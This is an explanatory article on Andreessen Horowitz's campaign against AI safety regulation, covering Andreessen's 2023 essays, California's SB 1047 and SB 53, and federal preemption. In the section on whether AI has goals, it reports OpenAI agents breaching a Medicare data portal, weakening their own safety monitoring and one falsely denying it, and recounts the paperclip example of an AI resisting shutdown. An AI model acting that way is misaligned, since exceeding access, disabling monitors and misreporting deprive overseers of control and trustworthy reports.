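# Andreessen Horowitz and its campaign against AI safety regulation

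## The firm, its leaders and the case they made in 2023

Andreessen Horowitz is an American venture capital firm. It raises money from large investors, buys shares in young technology companies and earns a return when those companies grow. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the browser company Netscape, started the firm with Ben Horowitz in 2009. Most people in the industry call it a16z, because there are 16 letters between the first and last letters of its name. The firm manages $90 billion in assets, according to *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026).

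Since 2023 the founders have campaigned to keep governments from regulating how companies build AI. They want the law to punish harmful uses of AI and to place few duties on the people who build the models. They also want Congress to pass one national law that blocks the states from writing their own, which is known as federal preemption. Andreessen wrote in a November 2025 post, "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer." The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of the firm, includes the post in its profile of him.

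Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, which cost a great deal to train. Some developers keep these models' trained parameters private and sell access. Others publish the parameters, creating open-weight models that anyone can download, run and modify. Many people who want rules on AI development worry about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Andreessen has treated that worry as a mistake from the start, and much of the campaign's reasoning depends on his being right.

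### Money and people

AI is one of about a dozen areas in which the firm invests. George and Raghuram (2026) announced a bigger fund for maturing companies in *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform*, on the firm's website, which also lists crypto, health, consumer products, financial technology and infrastructure. The firm's AI holdings include Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, and TypeSafe AI. Its investment announcements for both appear beside *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (Andreessen Horowitz, 2026).

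Andreessen has also long sat on the board of Meta, the owner of Facebook and one of the largest technology companies in the world, as Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) points out. That fits poorly with the firm's claim to speak for "Little Tech", its name for startups. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) identified bad government policy as the number one threat to these startups.

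Collin McCune runs government affairs and the firm's political strategy. He came from the House Financial Services Committee, where he was deputy staff director, according to Andreessen Horowitz's *Collin McCune* profile. Jai Ramaswamy, the chief legal and policy officer, oversees legal, compliance and government affairs. Matt Perault heads AI policy and helps the firm's portfolio companies deal with AI rules. Andreessen Horowitz's *AI Policy* page listed all three in these posts in June 2026. That month the firm hired Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, as its first head of global affairs, according to Axios' *Anne Neuberger joins a16z to lead global affairs* (2026). Martin Casado, a general partner, has no policy title but argues the firm's case in public. By the end of August 2026, he had co-signed the announcement of the new Machine Age Fund with Horowitz and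 three others.

### "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen Horowitz published the campaign's founding text on its website on June 6, 2023. A week earlier, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Fortune (2023), Andreessen thought the mood in Washington was hysterical, and he wrote nearly 7,000 words in response.

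*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) defines AI as mathematics and code that teach computers to understand, combine and generate knowledge in roughly the way people do. The essay describes AI as a program like any other, which takes input, produces output, and is owned and controlled by people. If every AI system is a tool that someone controls, then every harm traces back to a person, and existing law can already deal with people.

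Andreessen then argues that AI would do good by extending human intelligence, which he says improves almost every outcome that social scientists measure, from income to health. In his account, every child would have a tutor, every scientist would have a collaborator, and generals would get better advice, so fewer people would die in war. He therefore considers building AI a moral obligation. In marginal notes on the text, the scholar Alan Jacobs pointed out an inconsistency. Andreessen describes the AI tutor as infinitely patient and compassionate, but a few pages later he insists that AI is only code and wants nothing.

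Andreessen explains why so many people are nevertheless afraid by using an idea from economics, "Baptists and bootleggers". During Prohibition, Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they believed it was ruining society, and bootleggers welcomed the ban because it gave them the market. In AI, Andreessen's Baptists are the people who sincerely fear catastrophe. His bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation created a small cartel of government-approved vendors, protected from startups and open-source competitors. He argues that the bootleggers usually win, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as an example. Congress passed it to tame banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks are now much larger.

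Economists call this outcome regulatory capture, meaning that established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. It is the best argument in the essay, partly because it doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions. A licensing process that costs a few million dollars is a trivial expense for a large laboratory but may put a company of ten people out of business. But the theory can only predict who gains from a rule, not whether the danger behind the rule exists. Andreessen concedes this when he writes that impugning motives is not enough and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits.

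He sorts those arguments into five risks.

The first fear is that AI will kill everyone. Andreessen calls this a category error. He argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution shaped them to, and AI has no such history. "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals," he writes, because it is not alive, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. He says he mostly hears in reply that nobody can prove it won't happen. Although he promised to address the merits, he then returns to motives, saying that some of the fearful are boasting about the importance of their own work, some are paid to be afraid, and the movement as a whole resembles an apocalyptic cult.

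The second risk Andreessen addresses is that AI will ruin society with hateful or false output. Drawing on his years around social media, he accepts that some content is illegal everywhere, but argues that any system for restricting speech grows because governments and pressure groups keep asking for more restrictions. He says "AI alignment" is the same thing under a new name. Researchers generally use "alignment" differently, to mean making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and many of the people who work on it are the ones he discusses under the first risk.

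Andreessen argues that fears about job losses rest on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy holds a fixed quantity of work. In his account, machines raise productivity, prices fall, people spend what they save on other things, and new industries hire. Wages also rise, because employers pay workers according to what they can produce. If machines replaced all existing labour, he predicts, prices would fall to near zero and the economy would enter an unprecedented boom. His reasoning is weakest in this extreme case, because it requires that people still do something better or more cheaply than machines, and he does not say what that would be if machines could take each new job as well.

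Andreessen responds to the fear that AI will increase inequality by arguing that a technology's owner makes the most money by selling it to the whole world. He cites Tesla, which used sales of an expensive sports car to pay for cheaper models.

Andreessen accepts the fifth risk, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He thinks a ban would be hopeless because AI is built from mathematics and code that anyone with an internet connection can get, and only a totalitarian state could suppress them. He wants governments instead to enforce existing criminal law, which already covers hacking and bioweapons, ban any new bad use that turns up, and use AI for defence. These proposals outline the firm's whole later campaign, which favours use rules, which punish harmful things people do with AI, over development rules, which bind those who build models before any harm occurs. The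 claim that AI is too widespread to control fits models that developers have already released. It fits the next frontier model less well, because training one takes money and specialised chips on a scale that few organisations can manage and that governments can see.

Andreessen ends with what he regards as the greatest danger, that China will achieve dominance in AI and spread its use for controlling populations. He therefore argues that big companies and startups should build as fast as they can, and that government should neither protect the big companies nor help the startups. He wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI, and he wants government to work with industry on defence and on beating China.

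### The manifesto

Four months later, on October 16, 2023, Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. At the time, he was invited to the next of the AI forums that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was holding for legislators, according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). In the manifesto, Andreessen argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth and that nearly everything good depends on growth. He also strengthens his earlier answer on inequality by citing the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators capture about 2% of the value they create and the rest goes to society.

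In June, Andreessen had described building AI as an obligation. In the manifesto he went further, claiming that any slowing of AI will cost lives and that deaths which a prevented AI could have averted are "a form of murder". He also listed enemies, which he said were ideas, not people. They include existential risk, trust and safety, tech ethics, risk management and the Precautionary Principle, the doctrine that a new technology should wait until there is good reason to think it safe. The list also includes regulatory capture and monopolies.

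A commentator in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) thought Andreessen should have stopped before the list, because the case that delay can be deadlier than the technology was powerful by itself. Opponents most need to answer that part. If AI shortens the search for a cancer drug by five years, some patients will die because of a five-year pause, though nobody will be able to identify them.

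But deaths from moving too fast have to be counted the same way. Suppose a one-year delay lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives in expectation. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, and AI would prevent only some of those deaths. Andreessen could fairly object that nobody can measure that percentage point. But the charge of murder holds only if the figure is close to zero, and the manifesto's case for that depends on the June argument that AI cannot have goals.

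### Goals without wants

That argument is that AI is not alive, so it has no goals and therefore poses no danger of its own making. Critics dispute that something must be alive to have goals. A chess program feels nothing about winning, yet it steers the board toward checkmate whatever its opponent does, and its moves are easiest to predict by assuming that it is trying to win. Developers of modern AI score a model's behaviour during training and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The model's resulting goals depend on what the scoring happened to reward, which may not be what the developers intended.

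The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has no malice toward anyone, but it turns resources that people need into paperclips, and it resists being switched off because it could then make no more. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rebuttal from another venture capital firm, uses this example and complains that Andreessen psychoanalyses people who worry about AI but spends only one sentence on the worry itself. This is a little unfair, since his questions about testing also concern the worry. But the criticism of that sentence seems right, because whether something is alive and whether it acts toward a goal are separate questions, as the chess program shows.

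The firm has mostly responded by holding its position. In August 2025, Andreessen was still arguing that AI is best understood as code, in the firm's podcast *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025). The firm has also recirculated its original podcast on the essay, The a16z Show's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), with a summary that still describes fears of existential catastrophe as misplaced. In April 2026, it reposted an interview in which Andreessen made a newer argument, that utopians and doomers both overestimate the pace of change because a messy world of 8 billion people absorbs technology slowly. That may well be true, but it is a claim about timing and doesn't address the question of goals.

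Others have developed his demand for a test further. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, written for their AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that people who predict catastrophe offer no standard argument and no single text that a critic could refute. One reader replied that accepting only empirical evidence is a way of refusing to hear an argument at all. Both have a point. A legislature should want more than a story before it restricts an industry, but nobody can observe extinction first and regulate afterwards. The earlier steps can be tested, however. If capable systems do pursue goals in ways their makers did not intend, agents doing ordinary work should sometimes exceed their instructions and sometimes interfere with whatever is monitoring them.

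By October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its own agents, most of them from May and June, according to Fortune in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June, one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". On October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied having done so. The company said this could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*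 (October 2026).

These cases count against Andreessen's assurance that people control AI as they control any other technology, because the technology's owner had not asked for what it did and could not fully explain why it had done it. They also weaken his answer to the fifth risk. Breaking into a government system is a crime, as he says, but hacking laws require a person who meant to do it, and in the Australian case there may be no such person. The agents can also do harm without "wanting" anything. An agent that disables a monitor because the monitor is in the way of its task does damage without malice, as one would expect from the paperclip story.

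The incidents are much weaker as evidence about extinction. Nineteen cases do not give a rate without the total number of tasks, and OpenAI's agents carry out an enormous number. People noticed, the reported harm was small, and nothing in these accounts suggests that an agent was seeking power or kept resisting once its operators stepped in. For a catastrophe to happen, systems would have to become far more capable, keep the same tendencies, and go on escaping correction when it mattered. Somebody on Andreessen's side can reasonably call the incidents malfunctions and expect engineers to fix them, as engineers fixed exploding boilers. But a fault is harder to find, and therefore harder to fix, when it also makes a system disable its monitoring and report that the monitoring is working. The incidents do not establish that AI threatens human survival, but they make it difficult to keep dismissing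 the possibility on the ground that a machine cannot have goals.

### Whose interests

Andreessen invited scrutiny of people's motives, and critics have examined his own. Jacobs wrote in his notes that Andreessen treats a researcher's salary as grounds for suspicion but never mentions that he himself gets richer the more AI succeeds. Under Andreessen's own theory, a bootlegger is anyone who profits from how the rules are written, which includes an investor in AI companies who profits when the rules are light.

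The most detailed attack of this kind comes from the Midas Project, an advocacy group that campaigns for tighter oversight of AI companies. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) presents the group's survey of 18 of the firm's investments. Johnston says they include AI companion apps with links to suicide, a platform that hosts thousands of deepfake models (96% of them aimed at identifiable women), and a company that wants to make cheating with AI normal in job interviews and on dates. He also lists gambling platforms and financial companies implicated in fraud.

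Johnston describes at length one of the firm's smaller investments, the $1 million that its Speedrun programme put into Doublespeed in October 2025. Doublespeed uses racks of real phones to operate fake social media accounts. The accounts search, scroll and comment until they pass as human, then post AI-generated advertising. The founder said in an interview that older people were the best niche for such content. He also said that supplement advertising of the kind he had worked on should probably be illegal. Johnston reports that a hacker got into Doublespeed's systems in December 2025, and that the leaked data revealed supplement advertising, among other things. Andreessen Horowitz did not respond to Johnston's request for comment.

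Johnston acknowledges that he picked the most notorious investments and did not sample the portfolio, so his eighteen bad cases don't show what proportion of the firm's investments are good. The firm also has some reason to want products that people trust, since venture funds hold their shares for many years and a company that loses its customers is worth little when they sell. That incentive is weaker for a stake as small as the one in Doublespeed. Venture returns come from a few very large successes, and losing a million dollars, or a small company's good name, does little harm to a firm with $90 billion.

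Almost all the harms on Johnston's list come from how AI is used, not from how frontier models are built. They include deepfakes, fake accounts and AI companions that fail vulnerable users. Andreessen has said since 2023 that the law should address harms of this kind. The rules on use that the firm says it supports would cover some of its own companies.

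## California's SB 1047 and the argument from startups

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which put legal duties on companies that build the largest AI models. Andreessen had opposed this kind of rule on AI development in his 2023 essays, and the firm campaigned against the bill until Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The essays had argued mainly that AI is not dangerous, but the firm's main argument in California was that startups would pay for the precautions.

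*The Little Tech Agenda* came out on July 5, during the fight over SB 1047. In it, Andreessen and Horowitz repeat the argument that incumbents use regulation to shut out startups, and they blame this for economic stagnation. They also promise to support politicians who support Little Tech and oppose those who oppose it, regardless of party or positions on other issues.

The firm still wanted lawmakers to regulate how AI is used instead of how it is developed. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, points out that Congress put no such burdens on the protocols underneath the web and email. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not tell factories how to make hammers. Perault proposes training prosecutors to enforce existing law in cases that involve AI. He would limit new laws to risks for which there is evidence, and would count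 any loss of competition as one of their drawbacks.

Martin Casado bases his argument about evidence on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what already exists. A chatbot that repeats a poison recipe found in any library adds almost no danger. On this view, a government should find out how much danger AI adds before it writes a rule.

### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power that cost more than $100 million. The most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that computing power, according to a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning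 a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which comes close to Casado's test of marginal risk.

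Before training a covered model, a developer would have to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of one. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

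If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could sue for up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill did not require developers to have a licence.

Several of these terms date from August 2024, when Wiener amended the bill after objections from industry. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener removed the penalty of perjury for false safety certifications and dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. He added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. He also replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance"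 of safety with one to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law.

### The firm's campaign

The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. On June 19, the firm published an interview, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, in which general partner Midha (2024) urged listeners to call their Assembly members and ask for a no vote. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and called the safety concerns largely science fiction. Fortune (2024) reported that the firm also released an open letter saying the bill would stifle open-source AI.

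On July 1, Wiener answered the firm and Y Combinator, a startup incubator that also opposed the bill, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He disputed their claims one at a time and complained that neither had sent him a detailed alternative. Jai Ramaswamy replied for the firm on August 2 in a 14-page letter (a16z, 2024). He defended the firm's claims and added the objection that the bill would unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, but he did not propose substitute wording.

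The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to the legislative record on FastDemocracy. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine, but many other groups were lobbying too, so the votes alone do not show how much the firm achieved.

### Startups

Wiener said the bill reached only large labs. The firm replied that many startups, including several in its own portfolio, had raised well over $100 million to train models. The bill measured the cost of training a single model, not the money a company had raised. But the firm had a point, because a startup can also be a large lab. One that spent $120 million on computing power for a single model could have had the same duties as Google.

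The firm's claims about smaller companies were weaker. It warned in its August letter that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. Yet even in the June version, a company became a "developer" only by doing the initial training or a very large amount of fine-tuning. The firm also counted three existing models above the 3 × 10^25 threshold, based on the computing power used to train them initially. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached 10^26, so none of the three was covered.

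Midha argued that as AI became more efficient, the threshold would "quickly expand" to cover small developers. Efficiency would have the opposite effect, because a model that needs fewer operations to reach the same capability is more likely to fall below the threshold. Cheaper computing would also leave more models below the $100 million cutoff. The firm was right that more models would reach the computing threshold as training runs grew. At the growth rate its letter cited, 4.1 times a year, the leading models would have gone from a tenth of the threshold to the full amount in about 20 months. But the bill would have affected only developers that spent more than $100 million on a model.

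A startup that spent $3 million fine-tuning a covered open-weight model to read medical records would have no duties as a developer under the bill. Its spending would be well under the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the price at which the bill's two main thresholds coincide, $3 million would buy 3 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of the fine-tuning threshold.

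The August amendments matter if computing gets cheaper. At a tenth of the price, the same $3 million would buy 3 × 10^25 operations. The June version had no dollar floor for fine-tuning, so the startup would then have become a developer with the full set of duties. It would still have been exempt under the final version, and no agency could have lowered the floor. The firm was right to complain that fine-tuning had no cost threshold, and Wiener added one.

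The firm's theory of regulatory capture also fits this case badly. If the bill protected large companies from startups, large companies should have welcomed it. But OpenAI opposed it, according to *Lies and deception*, an article critical of the firm's campaign. So did a coalition that included IBM and Meta, on whose board Andreessen sits. The firm itself wrote in its letter that nearly every major developer and investor had concerns. A large company may dislike a rule even if it hurts rivals more, but this opposition makes it hard to claim that the incumbents arranged the bill for their own benefit.

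### Open-weight models

The startup in the example still needs somebody to release the model it builds on, and the firm's case was strongest on this point. A developer that publishes a model's parameters has little control over what happens after the download, as the coalition with Meta and IBM argued in a letter quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The bill still required the original developer to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause a critical harm.

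The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which supported the bill, doubted in June that developers could do this. Under the version it studied, the original developer was responsible for a copy until someone else fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing power used in the original training. The committee compared that threshold with leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process). OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of the original data. A developer would have had to anticipate an enormous range of changes that other people could make with little extra training.

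The amendments narrowed this problem but did not remove it. The developer was responsible only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm, so it would not be responsible for an attack that could have been carried out just as well without the model. The final definition of a modified copy mentioned fine-tuned copies only where the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, so it is unclear whether the startup's $3 million version counted as one.

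The firm also objected to the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch". Wiener said the requirement had never applied to models outside a developer's control. But the June definition required a shutdown of "a covered model" and mentioned control only for modified copies, so the firm could reasonably read it as covering models the developer no longer controlled. The final text limited the requirement to models the developer controlled.

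So the bill would probably have discouraged some releases. Whether that is a fault in the bill depends on the model. The developer of a model that adds nothing to a terrorist's abilities could still have run the tests and published it, at some expense. But the bill was meant to discourage the release of a model that a small team could turn into a guide to making a biological weapon, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

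### Jail

The firm warned in its June interview that developers could go to jail, and Midha said no rational founder would risk "jail time or financial ruin" to advance the field. Y Combinator went further and claimed that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener called that claim false because perjury requires knowingly lying under oath, not just making a wrong prediction.

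The bill did include a criminal penalty at that stage, because company officers had to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury. In its August letter, the firm argued that honest officers would struggle to swear to something as uncertain as the size of a possible catastrophe. They might list every conceivable danger to protect themselves, which would make the certificates less useful. That is a sensible objection to the June text, and the August amendments removed the perjury penalty. The objection is much narrower than the claim that a founder could go to prison because a customer misused a model.

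Midha also said that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be used for harm. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than "full certainty or practical certainty". The firm quoted that definition in its letter six weeks later.

Wiener also overstated his case. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe then occurred. The June version also allowed action against an imminent threat, and the bill did not limit civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger until the August amendments.

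### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29, mainly because it sorted models by size and cost. He wrote that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous as a large one, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it didn't account for whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large model performed them.

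The firm had made related arguments. Midha compared counting operations to judging a car by the steel in it, and the firm had long wanted the law to focus on how people use AI. Newsom also shared its worry about innovation. But his message did not mention startups, open-weight models or criminal penalties, the three subjects on which the firm had campaigned hardest.

Newsom disagreed with the firm about the need for regulation. He wrote that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting and that safety protocols "must be adopted". He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and said that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. His objection about small models is a reason for a broader law than SB 1047, whereas the firm wanted a narrower one or none.

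That December, Casado said he no longer wanted to drive the conversation about AI regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). The firm kept campaigning, and Perault's essay appeared the following month.

### Can the law wait for harm?

The best argument for regulating only the use of AI is that courts already know how to judge harmful use. They have centuries of practice in deciding what counts as fraud, and a fraud law does not go out of date when somebody invents a better model, whereas a threshold of 10^26 operations does. The threshold is exact, and a company can check it before training begins, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Lawmakers who write safety rules for a technology they barely understand may also require the wrong precautions.

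The hammer comparison works because a hammer does limited damage and somebody has to swing it. Governments approve the design of medicines and aircraft before anyone can sell them, because one mistake can kill many people who had no way to check the product. If frontier models can cause harm on that scale, they are more like aircraft than hammers.

Punishment also deters less as the harm grows. Suppose a company worth $2 billion releases a model that enables $50 billion of damage. A court that took everything the company owned would recover only 4% of the loss, so the company has too little reason to spend money on preventing it. If the developer has no liability, as Midha proposed, it pays nothing. Criminal law can deter people who fear prison, but some terrorists do not, and the Australian breach may have had no human culprit. The newsletter thezvi adds that limits on use do little once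 an unsafe system exists, because nobody can enforce them on every user or on the system itself.

Defenders of the principle can answer that this argument assumes a catastrophe for which there was no evidence in 2024, while the costs of regulation would have begun immediately. Marginal risk is a fair standard for settling that dispute. But someone has to measure how much risk a new model adds before it is released, and usually only the developer can. A duty to test models and publish the results is a rule about development, and it would produce the evidence Casado and Perault ask for.

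The firm's principle seems right for fraud, deepfakes and discrimination, since courts can punish the culprit and compensate the victim. But it fails for harms too large to compensate. Some rules on development may therefore be justified, though SB 1047 was not necessarily the right one.

### SB 53

Newsom convened a group of experts after the veto, and Wiener used their advice to expand a new bill, Senate Bill 53, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* in July 2025. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) keeps the 10^26 threshold but mostly requires companies to disclose what they do about safety.

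| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Limits on release | No release at unreasonable risk | None beyond the company's own framework |
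| Shutdown ability and outside audits | Both mandatory | Neither mandatory |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Largest civil penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, and it forbids developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers have to publish basic facts about their models and report incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to companies above the revenue line. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, the largest penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. Lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill before it passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

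Anthropic, the developer of Claude, supported the law, and Meta called it a positive step. According to Tech Policy Press, Collin McCune acknowledged that it contained "thoughtful provisions" for startups but objected that it regulated how companies develop the technology and risked "squeezing out startups". That objection is hard to reconcile with penalties that begin at $500 million in revenue. It makes more sense as a worry about later regulation. Legislators wrote in the law that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and require more legislation, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year. Still, by 2025 the firm was opposing a development rule that exempted nearly all of Little Tech from its penalties, so its objection went beyond the burden on startups.

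SB 53 was in force in late 2026, and California was still deciding how to implement parts of it (Ziosi, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). New York and Illinois had enacted similar laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). By then, the main criticism in California was that SB 53 did too little. It had not covered the first hacks by rogue AI, which involved OpenAI, and Wiener called the omission a mistake (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

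The reason is that the definition of a critical safety incident requires death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. A break-in that only exposes data meets none of these conditions. SB 1047 would have required a report, even if nobody had been hurt, whenever a model acted without a user's request and demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. That still might not have covered every break-in.

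State lawmakers questioned AI executives in October and called for broader safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Newsom had already ordered state agencies on September 18 to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent checks, wider incident reporting and kill switches (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Two years earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required both outside audits and a shutdown capability.

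## The Trump administration and the attempt to override state AI laws

In July 2024, while the firm was fighting SB 1047, Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump for president and explained why on their podcast, in an episode Techdirt quotes at length. They objected to President Biden's policies on AI, cryptocurrency and antitrust. They also complained that they had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, but never Biden himself. They had asked at least six times to meet Gary Gensler, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, but he never agreed. They accused him of campaigning against crypto, one of their largest areas of investment. Trump had dinner with them for three hours at his golf club in New Jersey.

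Andreessen read out a promise from Trump's platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Horowitz compared Biden's approach to outlawing cars because someone might one day build an uncontrollable one that went 500 miles an hour. He said government should regulate "when things start happening that do need regulation".

Early regulators do have to guess which dangers will turn up, but the comparison exaggerates what Biden had done. His administration required AI developers to share safety test results with the government, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). That requirement is closer to crash-testing cars than to banning them. Test results are also one way a government would learn that dangers had started to appear. Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day back in office.

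### Posts in government

Sriram Krishnan of a16z and David Sacks, another venture capitalist, joined the new administration, Sacks as the White House "AI czar". Both had left by August 2026, though Sacks still advised from outside, according to The Jerusalem Post. In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named Andreessen to the 13-member Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon on strategy and the technologies it should buy. Stanciuc (2026), in *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs*, points out that Andreessen's firm has billions invested in companies those decisions affect. The appointment is legal, but the public cannot see his financial disclosure. By October 2026 Andreessen was also one of Trump's science and technology advisers, ABC News reported.

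The firm's ideas had reached the administration well before Andreessen joined the Pentagon's board. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that he also suggested companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their competitors. Andreessen's 2023 essay had made the same argument about "bootleggers". When the White House published its AI Action Plan that July, Fortune (2025) wrote that the essay's worldview had almost entirely displaced the ethics and safety specialists of the Biden years. But much of the technology industry held similar views, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that a16z was responsible.

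### From a moratorium to an executive order

The firm began arguing for federal control within weeks of the inauguration. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model good enough to alarm Washington. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, Perault (2025) argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American developers and send users to foreign products. He wrote favourably of a bipartisan House task force's idea for a moratorium on state regulation, which would give researchers time to study the costs and benefits of AI rules.

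In March the firm sent the White House its advice for the Action Plan. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) repeated the firm's preference for rules on how AI is used and asked for federal leadership over the market for AI models. It also called for a national institute to give startups computing power and data.

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into that summer's budget bill. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. "We supported the moratorium," Perault said afterwards in a16z's podcast *Who Regulates AI?*, though he understood why state lawmakers disliked the word. In a16z's 2026 episode *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, McCune called the moratorium "the right thing to do" and said that it almost passed. The final vote was not close, although the bargaining before it may have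 been.

McCune and Perault also complained that critics had misdescribed the moratorium as a ban on all state action. They had a point, because it exempted laws that apply to everyone, such as an ordinary fraud statute. But Perault acknowledged that the firm's own position allowed more state laws, including fraud laws aimed specifically at AI, which the exemption did not cover. The firm had therefore backed a measure that blocked more state laws than its own principle required.

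In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI regulation. Johnston credits the firm with successfully pushing for it. An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot cancel a state's law, so preemption still needed Congress. The order also gave the White House 180 days to produce guidance for legislators, as Perault explained in the 2026 podcast. The resulting framework proposed overriding state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" while leaving states their traditional police powers and control over zoning. Perault was pleased that it contained few rules on AI development.

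### The nine-pillar roadmap

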